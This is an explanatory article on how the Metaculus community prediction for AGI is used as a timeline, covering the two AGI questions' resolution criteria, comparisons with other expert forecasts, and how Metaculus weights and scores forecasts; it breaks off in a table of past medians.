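# Metaculus forecasts as AI timelines: relying on the crowd's date and building a model of one's own

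## What Metaculus is and how its AGI date came to be used as a timeline

Metaculus is a public website where people forecast future events and are scored on their accuracy. For each question, the site combines everyone's forecasts into one published estimate, called the community prediction. On 6 December 2026, the community prediction for the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* was 15 April 2030, based on forecasts from about 1,900 people.

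People who follow AI often quote the Metaculus date as the answer to when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI usually means AI that can handle roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can, but the term has no agreed definition, so a date for it means little without the test the forecasters had in mind. Metaculus writes that test into each question as resolution criteria, the conditions that decide when and how the question is settled. The general AI question opened in August 2020. An older question, from January 2020, asks about the first "weakly general" system and has easier criteria. Quoted dates can come from either question.

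### A scored forecasting site

The site dates from 2015. Its founders include the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Metaculus notes that Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI and other powerful technologies. In 2022 Metaculus became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with public purposes written into its charter. Metaculus (2022) said it made the change because its partners were nonprofits, foundations, public agencies and academic researchers. That summer it had also received $5.5 million in core funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to its review of the year.

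Anyone can open an account and forecast. Users can propose questions too, though moderators choose among the proposals and edit them, and only the site's administrators can declare an outcome. Metaculus counts about three million predictions on some 21,000 questions, of which about 9,200 have resolved. Not all of the competitors are human any more. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the site's summer forecasting cup that August. (De Neufville works with a company that enters one.)

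On Metaculus, forecasters enter a probability or, for a date question, a spread of probability over possible dates. The site then takes a median that gives recent entries more weight. Forecasters can earn leaderboard places, medals and, in tournaments, cash prizes. News reports sometimes group Metaculus with betting markets, but its forecasters don't buy or stake anything. In a prediction market, traders buy shares in an event they think is more likely than the price implies, and the price serves as the forecast. Metaculus also differs from an opinion poll about how worried people are, because its forecasts can be checked against what happens.

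Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so forecasters score best on average by entering the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a forecaster who believes that an event has an 80% chance. Entering 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it does not, for an expected gain of 28. Entering 90% would earn 85 points or lose 232, which lowers the expected gain to 21.

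Forecasters receive those points only once a question has an outcome. The general AI question has none yet, so its forecasters have no final scores on it, though they may have long records on elections and epidemics.

### Timelines, medians and models

An *AI timeline* is a person's or group's probability distribution over when a stated level of AI will arrive. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a timeline for the full automation of coding at an AI developer. He gave it a 10% chance of happening by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. In conversation, people shorten a timeline to its *median*, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, so Lifland's becomes "2032". This omits the 10% chance that the milestone comes after 2085 or never.

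The *quartiles*, the dates by which the forecast reaches 25% and 75%, show some of the spread that the median leaves out. A forecaster who gives AGI a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2031 and 75% by 2040 has quartiles of 2028 and 2040, and sees an even chance that it arrives between those years. The Metaculus date is also a median, so the forecast is that AGI, as the question defines it, is about as likely to arrive before 15 April 2030 as after. The day and month come from the calculation and are no reason to expect AGI in that particular April.

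An *independent impression* is what someone would believe from their own reading of the evidence, leaving aside other people's conclusions. For example, a student might study trends in computing power and test results and arrive at a median of 2040 before looking up anyone's forecast. An *all-things-considered view* also gives weight to other people's conclusions, and is the belief the person acts on. If the student learns that the crowd expects 2030 and starts planning around 2036, their all-things-considered view is 2036, while their independent impression is still 2040. The distinction matters when people compare forecasts, because a student who reports 2036 to a friend is passing on part of the crowd's opinion as though it were new.

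A *personal model* is a set of stated assumptions from which a person can derive a timeline and work out what evidence would change it. It need not involve much mathematics. A simple example is "The length of the software tasks that AI can finish keeps doubling at its recent pace, and AGI requires finishing tasks about a year long." This yields a date, and a slower doubling would push that date back. The AI Futures Project built a far more elaborate model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extends the measured trend in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, then adjusts for limits on chips, money and staff, and for the help that AI gives to AI research. The group concedes that only some of the inputs come from data and the rest are guesses, but readers can change any guess on a website and see how the date moves.

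With Lifland's inputs the model gave a median of late 2030. Lifland's all-things-considered median was mid-2032, later mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for possible shortages of training data. (The group uses the phrase a little more broadly than the definition above, since most of that gap came from doubts about the model and not from other people's opinions.)

### Three meanings of deference

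*Deference* means adopting someone else's estimate, or moving towards it, because they hold it and not because of their reasons. People use the word for at least three practices, which differ greatly in how much they require of the person deferring.

The simplest way to use the Metaculus date is to copy it. Someone looks up the question, sees April 2030, and from then on says that AGI will probably come around 2030. When the forecast changes, they change their belief too, and the only reason they can give is that the forecast changed.

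People need a date of their own before they can move it towards the crowd's. If a student's own median is 2040 and the crowd's is 2030, giving the crowd half the weight leads to 2035, and giving it a quarter leads to 2037 or 2038. The weight reflects how much someone trusts the crowd relative to themselves, and most people pick it by feel.

To treat the crowd's date as evidence, a forecaster compares how likely the crowd would be to show that date if AGI were near with how likely it would be if AGI were not. Suppose the forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, which is odds of 3 to 7, and judges that a crowd like this one is twice as likely to show a median of 2030 if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. The odds double to 6 to 7, and the chance rises to about 46%. If the forecaster instead judges that the crowd would be equally likely to show 2030 either way, because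 enthusiasts fill it or because everyone in it reads the same few blogs, the odds stay at 3 to 7. The date can therefore change the estimate a lot or not at all, depending on facts about the crowd that somebody has to find out.

The Metaculus community prediction is more accurate than most of the individual forecasters who contribute to it, so a forecaster could earn decent scores by copying it. To discourage this, Metaculus hides the community prediction for an initial period on many tournament questions, and on some it counts forecasts from that period more heavily.

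### Who has relied on the date

The clearest case of giving the crowd an explicit weight is the *Literature review of TAI timelines*, published by the research group Epoch AI in January 2023. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The review separated forecasts based on explicit models from those based on judgement. It put Metaculus in the judgement group, along with a survey of 738 machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, the personal timelines of the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the writer Holden Karnofsky, and a forecast by Samotsvety, a team with strong results on Metaculus and in other contests. Epoch's staff each estimated how likely every source was to be well calibrated on this problem, meaning that events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They then averaged their estimates to set the weight for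 each source.

| Judgement-based forecast | Weight | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 28% | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 0.23 | 29% | 63% | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 15% | 60% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 24% | 44% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey | 0.08 | 12% | 40% | 2059 |
| Weighted combination | | 25% | 57% | 2045 |

To combine the forecasts, Epoch converted each probability to odds (63% becomes 0.63/0.37, or about 1.7), raised the odds to the power of the source's weight and multiplied the results. This gave a 57% chance by 2050. Without Metaculus, and with the other four weights scaled up to replace its share, the same calculation gives about 55%. Metaculus was the second most trusted source, with a weight of 0.23, but including it changed the result by only about two points because the crowd mostly agreed with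 the other sources. Part of that agreement may come from overlap, since Epoch's most trusted source was a team picked partly for its members' results on Metaculus.

Epoch also cautioned that the weights did not necessarily reflect its staff's all-things-considered timelines, and that the forecasts were not all about quite the same thing. It called Metaculus's general record strong but its accuracy on long-range AI questions unclear. At the time, 314 forecasters had contributed to the Metaculus figure, about a sixth of the present number.

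The writer Benjamin Todd used the date more loosely in a 2025 overview for non-experts, as one of five sets of forecasts. The five groups were the heads of AI companies, AI researchers in general, Metaculus, a panel of superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) and Samotsvety. The Metaculus crowd then gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2031. Todd suspected that Metaculus drew people with an unusual interest in AI, found none of the five groups especially reliable, and put some weight on each. Todd concluded only that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion, and preferred to reason from the drivers of AI progress for anything firmer. Eighteen months later, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judged that most forecasters, Todd included, had expected slower progress than occurred.

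The AI Futures Project relied less on the crowd's date, which it used for comparison and not as an input to its model. Before presenting that model in December 2025, it reviewed other ways of arriving at a timeline, starting with trusting experts. It cited an aggregate of forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold (a prediction market that runs mainly on play money) that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. It said it made its own forecast because the experts disagree and most of them seem not to have thought deeply about the question.

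All three of these users say where the number came from and what they did with it. News coverage tends to give less detail. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the Metaculus community expected an announcement of weak AGI in January 2026, whereas about a year earlier it had expected one in October 2042. The article credits the community in its text, but the subheading above the passage, "General AI is now expected much sooner", leaves out who expects it. A reader who remembers only the subheading and the year won't know who made the forecast or how AGI was defined. It is hard to tell from published work how many people hold their timelines this way, since people who copy a date rarely write about doing so.

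### Why people reach for it

The Metaculus date came to be used as a timeline in large part because it is convenient. It is free and public, and it changes as forecasters revise their entries, whereas a survey of researchers is out of date by the time its results appear. Until recently the alternatives were poor. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) recalls that hiring a team of superforecasters took weeks and cost thousands of dollars, which left prediction markets and Metaculus, with their limited stock of general-interest questions. The arrival of AGI is one of those questions. Alexander adds that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions at far lower cost, though how well their skill carries over to less traditional ones is still unclear.

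The other attraction is that the forecasters have something to lose, if only points. Commentators seldom face consequences for a bad prediction, and Metaculus presents itself as the remedy. Its *Less Noise, More Truth* calls the AGI question one of the site's most cited and a valuable resource for people trying to make sense of AI. It supports this with Metaculus' general record, including a place in the 99.5th percentile of a large prediction contest in 2023. That is good evidence that the method works on questions that resolve within a year or so, but a contest result cannot show whether it works as well on a question that has been open since 2020.

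Metaculus gives visitors the date without explaining it. Forecasters can argue in the comments, and users have attached a list of "key factors" to the general AI question, including a collapse in funding for AI companies, strong regulation by the US government and a Chinese war against Taiwan, but nobody could work out 15 April 2030 from such a list. In *Predictions as public works project*, a post about its plans, Metaculus wrote that newcomers do not know what to do with a 75% forecast, and that using a forecast well requires understanding where it comes from.

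## What the two AGI questions ask

Each of the two AGI questions on Metaculus requires a single piece of software to pass four tests. Between them, the two sets of tests cover conversation, exam questions, programming, a video game and the assembly of a model car. Neither question requires the system to do a job, make a discovery or earn money.

### The weak AGI question

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, wrote the older question. (Metaculus lists authors by user name.) The question describes its tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. According to a republished copy, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), the system must be able to:

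- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges question a machine and a person by text and try to tell which is which. The test must be of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots.
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande data set. Each item asks what an ambiguous word refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy.
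- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam. In 2016 that took a score of 600. The system sees only images of the exam pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen image and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

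The system also has to be "unified", which means integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during the game. This requirement rules out a bundle of specialised programs, one for each test.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thinks the Atari game is the only test AI has yet to pass. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported in February that he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. However, the question requires a single model to pass every test. A newer model could very likely match all three results, but someone would have to run it on all the tests and publish the results.

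The Winograd and SAT tests are easy to run, since the questions and answers already exist. But the question requires a robust version of the Winograd challenge, so a high score on the original, which has far fewer sentences, may not count. The limit on SAT exams in the training data could be a bigger problem, because AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text from the web and seldom publish exactly what it contains. Even if a model answered every SAT question correctly, outsiders might be unable to check that it had seen fewer than ten exams.

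*Montezuma's Revenge* is a harder test to arrange. The game gives few points, and only after a long run of correct moves, so a program that learns from its score gets little feedback. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that AI met the weak AGI question "in spirit" some time ago, and that the question remains open mainly because one unified system has to learn this game in under 100 hours. There is little commercial reason to attempt it. A commenter in the discussion *Is weakly general AI already possible* suggested that if OpenAI could already build such a system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when anyone would find it worthwhile. It is also unclear what "learn" means for a model whose training data included walkthroughs of the game.

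### The end of the Loebner Prize

Nobody can win a Loebner silver medal any more. The contest last used its traditional format in 2018 and stopped after running without judges in 2019. Metaculus opened a separate question about the medal, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), in September of that year and resolved it as "ambiguous" about a month later. The weak AGI question avoided that outcome because it only requires a test "of the type" that would win silver, but someone still has to decide which tests count as that type.

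*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post, reconstructed the format of the finals from archived web pages. Four judges each questioned four chatbots and four people, one of each per 25-minute round. A chatbot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post points out that even a perfect imitation of a person would sometimes lose by chance. If each judge could only guess, the chatbot would fool at least two of the four about 69% of the time. That makes it hard to say what "reliably" passing would involve.

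The difficulty also depends on who the judges are. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* reports that the organisers of the first Loebner contest recruited judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people without special expertise in computer science. Metaculus administrators have interpreted the criterion more strictly, and expect reasonably well-informed judges who actively try to identify the machine. Mollick's claim for GPT-4.5 is much easier to accept under the looser standard.

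The 2023 post described this as the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one with an opponent, a judge who can keep pressing on any weak point. The chatbot also has to hide what it knows. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, said that giving the exact population of Norway would not seem very human. Companies that sell AI assistants have little use for a model that pretends to know less than it does, so a serious attempt would probably need a specially trained version and someone to pay for the judges.

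### The general AI question

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, wrote the second question, which describes its tests only as achievable by "at least some humans". The system must be able to:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to unmask the machine. One success is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed.
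- assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, when given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people. Again, one success is enough.
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020.
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Only the system's first answer to each problem counts, and the program has to pass every check.

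This question has a "unified" clause too, with model assembly in place of the video game.

The wording has changed since 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, preserves an older version that also required at least 75% in every MMLU subject. That minimum was gone by March 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* saved the page. The test is now a little easier, since a score below 75% in one subject no longer disqualifies a system, and forecasts from different years do not refer to exactly the same event.

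Any developer could run MMLU and APPS quickly, and AI's recent progress in programming makes a pass on APPS easy to believe. The research group METR measures AI systems by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a human expert. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on roughly three-hour tasks, which are far longer than a typical interview problem. But resolving the question requires a result on APPS itself, and developers have little reason to publish scores on a 2021 benchmark when customers are comparing models on newer ones.

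The two-hour Turing test requires skilled judges, human participants and a model that will pretend to be human. A related Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), had a median of May 2029 in October 2025, while the general AI question had a median of 2033. Different groups of forecasters answered the two questions, and only 175 people had answered the Turing question, but the gap suggests that the crowd expected another of the general AI question's requirements to take longer.

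The most likely candidate is the model car. Language models have become much better at controlling robots, as *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) shows in its report on Anthropic's experiments with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks by itself, and people with AI help took 181 minutes to finish them. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one alone in under ten minutes. But fitting the small parts of a car kit takes much more dexterity than steering a robot across a room. A robotics company would also have to supply the hands and spend time on a hobby kit instead of demonstrating warehouse work or housework. The question accepts a "sufficiently similar" demonstration, though, so a robot that assembled another intricate product from a manual might be enough.

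### How the questions could resolve

The tests could therefore stay unmet for years just because nobody runs them. Both questions have ways around this. The general AI question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The weak question can also resolve through a demonstration or a developer's statement, with a similar vote if people disagree about a particular system.

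A committee could thus settle the general AI question without anyone building the Ferrari, but its members would have to decide whether the system could have built it. That would be easy if household robots were repairing washing machines, but hard if the best AI systems had never controlled a robotic hand. So a forecast for this question is partly a forecast of what three people would conclude from incomplete evidence.

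The date can also be retroactive. Both questions resolve to the day when somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement comes much later. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 for weak AGI, with a lower quartile of 23 September 2026. Taken literally, the crowd saw about a 25% chance that a qualifying system was already public a month earlier. (Some of that may come from old forecasts that people hadn't revised.)

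### When the tests and the economy come apart

A system could pass all of the general AI tests and change very little. The criteria put no limit on cost, so a model that needed a million dollars of computing to assemble one toy car would count. They also don't require a system to work unsupervised for weeks, learn a new job or recover from its own mistakes. A developer could train a single large model specifically on the listed tasks, which would arguably satisfy the "unified" clause without making the model any better at other tasks.

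Some people expect this to happen. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether the market's creator will consider the system that resolves the Metaculus question to be AGI. The creator's rough standard is whether the system has any fundamental limitation that would stop it from running a company or developing new medicines. In April 2026 the market gave a 76% chance that the question was too weak, but only a handful of people had traded, so the figure reflects few opinions.

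The opposite mismatch matters at least as much to anyone planning a career or a policy. AI could take over most office work while robots still struggled with small screws, and the general AI question might then stay open through enormous economic change. A commenter on the 2023 Loebner post objected similarly to the Turing test, arguing that fully automating AI research matters more than imitating a person. The commenter expected the automated researchers to produce a system that could pass the test soon afterwards. If so, the mismatch would be brief, because the AI that transformed the economy would soon be able to build the car too. The post's author replied that automating research might be even harder than winning the silver prize, since few humans are genius researchers.

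### Whether forecasters predict the fine print

The criteria matter less if forecasters ignore them and answer the question in the title. Metaculus users disagree about how common that is. Some say that regular forecasters are used to checking how a question's wording differs from its intent, and complain when others quote the date as though it referred to AGI in the everyday sense. Others doubt that most of the crowd has read the criteria.

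There are signs that some forecasters read the criteria carefully and that others do not. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against the event because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" requirement, as a careful reader would. But in 2023 the Metaculus crowd gave weak AGI a 25% chance by July 2024, when the Loebner post's author found it hard to imagine any system passing the Turing test by then. The question was still open after July 2024, though a single miss at 25% proves very little.

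Asking similar people about different definitions gives better evidence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that the superforecasters' median date for an AI that could pass a list of tests much like Metaculus's was 2060. A survey after the tournament asked about AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, or to transform the economy to a comparable degree. The superforecasters gave that only a 13% chance by 2070. More of them answered the survey than the tournament question, and the survey offered no reward for accuracy, but the gap is too wide to have arisen if they had ignored the definitions.

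Wording can also affect answers more than it logically should. A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer than 69 years. The respondents seem to have pictured something different when the question mentioned occupations. Metaculus forecasters may also be reacting to the phrase "general AI system" in addition to the four tests, and nobody has measured how much each contributes to their forecast of April 2030.

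### The same years under different definitions

Other groups have published medians that look wildly inconsistent with the Metaculus date until one reads what they were forecasting.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weak AGI: four tests, including an Atari game | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | General AI: four tests, including a model car | April 2030 |
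| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | 80% success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters) |
| Same panel | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in nearly all non-physical work | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it comes before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers | 2027 |

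The panel's dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a system had to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it also had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Formally, the panel forecast when most of its own members would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it appears.

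The 2050 median is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, halfway between its median (2050) and its upper quartile (2065). The experts' overall median is therefore nearer 2057. Metaculus's April 2030 date has no such condition, so comparing it with 2050 understates the gap.

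Much of that gap comes from the definitions. The same experts who expected AGI in 2050 expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the superforecasters' two dates were 19 years apart. A 2030 date on Metaculus and a 2050 date from the experts doesn't necessarily mean that the experts expect much slower progress. The Metaculus tests don't require an AI to outperform good lawyers, accountants and engineers at an affordable price, and the panel might well have given an earlier date for the Metaculus list.

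The 2022 tournament gives the closest comparison of forecasts under matching definitions. It kept the two-hour Turing test, the exam questions and the programming problems, and replaced the model car with *Montezuma's Revenge*. The experts' median was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, while the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040. Dropping the robot should, if anything, have made the tournament's dates earlier. Hadshar and the institute's figures therefore suggest a real disagreement of at least six years between Metaculus and the experts, and twenty between Metaculus and the superforecasters. These forecasts are four years old, though, and the groups may have moved closer since.

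The AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for a *superhuman AI researcher*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Such a system doesn't need robotic hands or the ability to pass as human, so it could come years before general AI in the Metaculus sense. All of the project's forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of it arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

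The project also forecast AI that can automate all white-collar work, and its definition nearly matches the institute's definition of AGI. It requires AI to be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard than the institute's 90th percentile, but has no cost limit or panel vote. Lifland and colleagues gave this a 35–65% chance before 2028. The institute's median expert gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039 if it comes this century, or about 20% overall. A cost limit and a slow panel could explain a few years of delay, but hardly a difference this large between the forecasts.

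The difference runs to decades, and timing explains only a year or two of it. The institute's panel answered in April and May, months before METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. That estimate was the largest single influence on the AI Futures Project's update. But even in the previous forecast, the project's most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

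The main disagreement is over how quickly one milestone leads to the next. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project expect automated researchers to build better AI, which in turn builds still better AI, and other office work to be automated soon after. In their view, changing the definition of AGI moves the date by perhaps a year or two. The institute's panel put about twenty years between AI that can do day-long software tasks and AI that outperforms professionals in general, so in its view the choice of definition can move the date by decades.

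## How forecasts become one date and why the date moves

About 1,900 people have forecast the general AI question, but most have almost no influence on the published date of 15 April 2030. Metaculus gives the newest forecasts most of the weight, so a few dozen people can move the date by months. They may have learned something about AI, or they may just hold different views from earlier forecasters. Even without news, the date should change as time passes.

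### From one person's forecast to the community's

According to the Metaculus FAQ, forecasters answer a date question by drawing a curve over a range of dates rather than entering a single date. They use sliders to set where the curve peaks and how widely it spreads. They can combine up to five curves and choose how much each one counts. For example, someone who thinks AGI will arrive either soon or not for decades could put 60% on a narrow curve around 2029 and 40% on a broad one around 2060. The site turns the combined curve into a probability for every date in the range.

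The range for the general AI question ends in December 2199, and forecasters can put some of their probability beyond it. When 1,499 people had forecast the question, Metaculus showed a 1.7% chance that general AI would arrive after that or never.

Each person has one standing forecast, which they can replace or withdraw. Metaculus gives an example with a yes/no question and three forecasters. On the first day Alex enters 80% and Bailey enters 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. Cedar joins the next day with 20%, and the median becomes Bailey's 60% (the average would be 53%). Later Bailey withdraws, and the community prediction drops to 50%, the median of 80% and 20%, even though Alex and Cedar haven't changed their forecasts.

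On a date question, each forecaster gives Metaculus a probability curve over possible dates. Metaculus combines these into one community curve and publishes its median and quartiles. It leaves out bots by default, so the AI agents that do well in its tournaments don't directly affect the AGI date.

### Why the newest forecasts count most

Metaculus numbers the standing forecasts from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest (n = N) and gives each a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718. With 1,900 forecasts, √n is about 43.6 for the newest. For the forecast in position 1,813, √n is about 42.6, or 1 lower, so that forecast gets a little over a third of the newest one's weight.

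The weights add up to roughly 2(√N − 1)e^√N. The newest k forecasts therefore have a share of about

1 − [(√(N − k) − 1) / (√N − 1)] × e^(√(N − k) − √N).

For k = 87, the fraction in square brackets is 41.6/42.6, or 0.976, and the exponential is e^−1.01, or 0.364. Their product is 0.356, so the newest 87 forecasts carry about 64% of the weight.

| Forecasts, out of 1,900 | Share of the weight |
|---|---|
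| Newest 44 | 40% |
| Newest 59 | 50% |
| Newest 87 | 64% |
| Newest 200 | 91% |
| Oldest 950 | 0.0002% |

By the FAQ's rule of thumb, about √N people, here 44, must enter or revise a forecast to change the community prediction substantially. The number was smaller when the question had fewer forecasters. In 2022, when about 300 people had forecast the general AI question, its median went from 2043 to 2039 in one week with fewer than 20 new forecasts.

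The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. If nobody forecast for six months, the newest 87 would keep their 64% of the weight, whatever happened in the meantime. People who revise every month nearly always stay among the newest, while someone who thought hard about the question in 2023 and never returned has almost no influence. Forecasters who haven't changed their minds can enter the same forecast again to make it count as new.

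It is hard to say how far back the newest 87 forecasts go. The general AI question had about 1,800 forecasters in October 2025 and about 1,900 a year later, so if only newcomers had forecast, 87 forecasts would cover most of that year. Revisions by returning forecasters shorten the period, perhaps by a lot, but the published totals don't include them.

Old forecasts can now expire through a Metaculus feature called auto-withdrawal, for which Metaculus announced updates in June 2025. By default, a forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. This works well for a one-year question. But the general AI question opened on 23 August 2020 and is scheduled to close on 24 December 2199, so 10% of its lifetime is almost 18 years. A forecast made in December 2026 would by default stand until 2044. The weak AGI question runs for 180 years and has the same problem.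 Forecasters can choose a shorter period, but otherwise only the weights reduce the effect of old forecasts on the date.

Forgotten forecasts still increase N, which spreads the weight over more of the recent forecasts. If only 400 people had a standing forecast, the newest 40 would carry about two-thirds of the weight.

The weights also don't depend on skill. Until November 2024, Metaculus calculated a second estimate, the Metaculus Prediction, which it described as giving more weight to people with better past results and then "extremising" the combined forecast, or pushing it towards 0% or 100% to correct for common biases. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction. (The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better.) Retiring it therefore probably reduced accuracy only slightly. But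 a newcomer who forecasts AGI this morning gets slightly more weight than the site's best forecaster would after revising yesterday, and vastly more than if that forecaster had last revised in 2022.

### What forecasters gain by updating

The reward for keeping an AGI forecast current is tiny. Metaculus averages each person's score from the question's opening to its scheduled close, and the time before their first forecast and after an early resolution counts as zero. If the general AI question resolves on 15 April 2030, it will have been open for less than ten of its scheduled 179 years, and the remaining years will all count as zero.

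Suppose someone joins in December 2026 with the best forecast the site allows and keeps it until that resolution. The maximum score for a date question is 183 points on the Baseline scale, where a forecast that treats all dates as equally likely scores zero. Averaged over 179 years, the score is about 3.4 points. By contrast, someone who enters 80% on an ordinary yes/no question and keeps it until the question closes and resolves Yes earns 68 points.

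Forecasters lose even less by neglecting a forecast. Suppose a forecaster now believes an event has a 50% chance but has left an old forecast of 36% in place. On a yes/no question, 36% scores about −47 points if the event happens and +36 if it doesn't, for an expected loss of about 6 points. A forecast of 50% would score zero either way. If the old forecast stood for only one year out of 179, the expected loss would be about 0.03 points.

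Metaculus has a good reason for this rule. It gives the example of "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end. If the site left the time after an early Yes out of the average, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later, because only a Yes could end the question early. Counting that time as zero means forecasters do best by entering what they believe. On a question that may close 170 years early, it also means that honest forecasts earn almost no points.

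Metaculus also calculates a "spot" score from the forecast that stood at one fixed moment. According to Metaculus, that moment was 25 August 2020 for the general AI question and 20 January 2020 for the weak AGI question, in each case two days after the question opened. Forecasters who joined later can't earn a spot score on either question, and later revisions can't improve one.

Metaculus ranks people for Baseline Accuracy by adding up their scores across questions, so forecasting many questions helps. Forecasters who want to climb the leaderboard should therefore spend their time on questions that resolve soon. People who keep returning to the AGI questions presumably do so because the subject interests them, or because they want a widely quoted date to be right. Those motives may be more common among people with strong views about AI.

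An incentive to forecast many questions can also reward copying the crowd. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) examined the points system that Metaculus used until late 2023. One of them, then among the site's top 50 forecasters, thought that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the community median on every question. They also found that at least one of the top ten forecasters had done worse per question than the community prediction.

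Sempere and Lawsen argued that copying makes the community prediction slow to respond to news. People who copy the median across many questions to collect points seldom return to revise their forecasts, so anyone with new information has to outweigh many old copies. The recency weights discount old copies, but a fresh copy has full weight and reinforces the current median.

Suppose 1,900 people have standing forecasts of 36% on a yes/no question, and then news persuades everyone who returns that 50% is right. The median stays at 36% until the forecasts of 50% carry half the weight, which takes 59 returning forecasters. If every third one copies the displayed 36% instead, it takes about 116, so copying would roughly double the delay.

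Sempere and Lawsen thought that new users who start near the median and adjust it a little after thinking for themselves may improve the crowd's forecast, and that they get a lot of practice. Harm comes from people who add no thought of their own, and nobody has published a count of them on the AGI questions.

### How the two dates have moved

The weak AGI date fell by almost 17 years in about a year, then moved later, and has changed little since.

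| When | Weak AGI median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | |
| About 2023 | January 2026 | |
| Probably 2025 (1,675 forecasters) | 16 April 2027 | January 2026 – May 2030 |
| Mid-October 2025 | 15 August 2027 | March 2026 – March 2031 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | |
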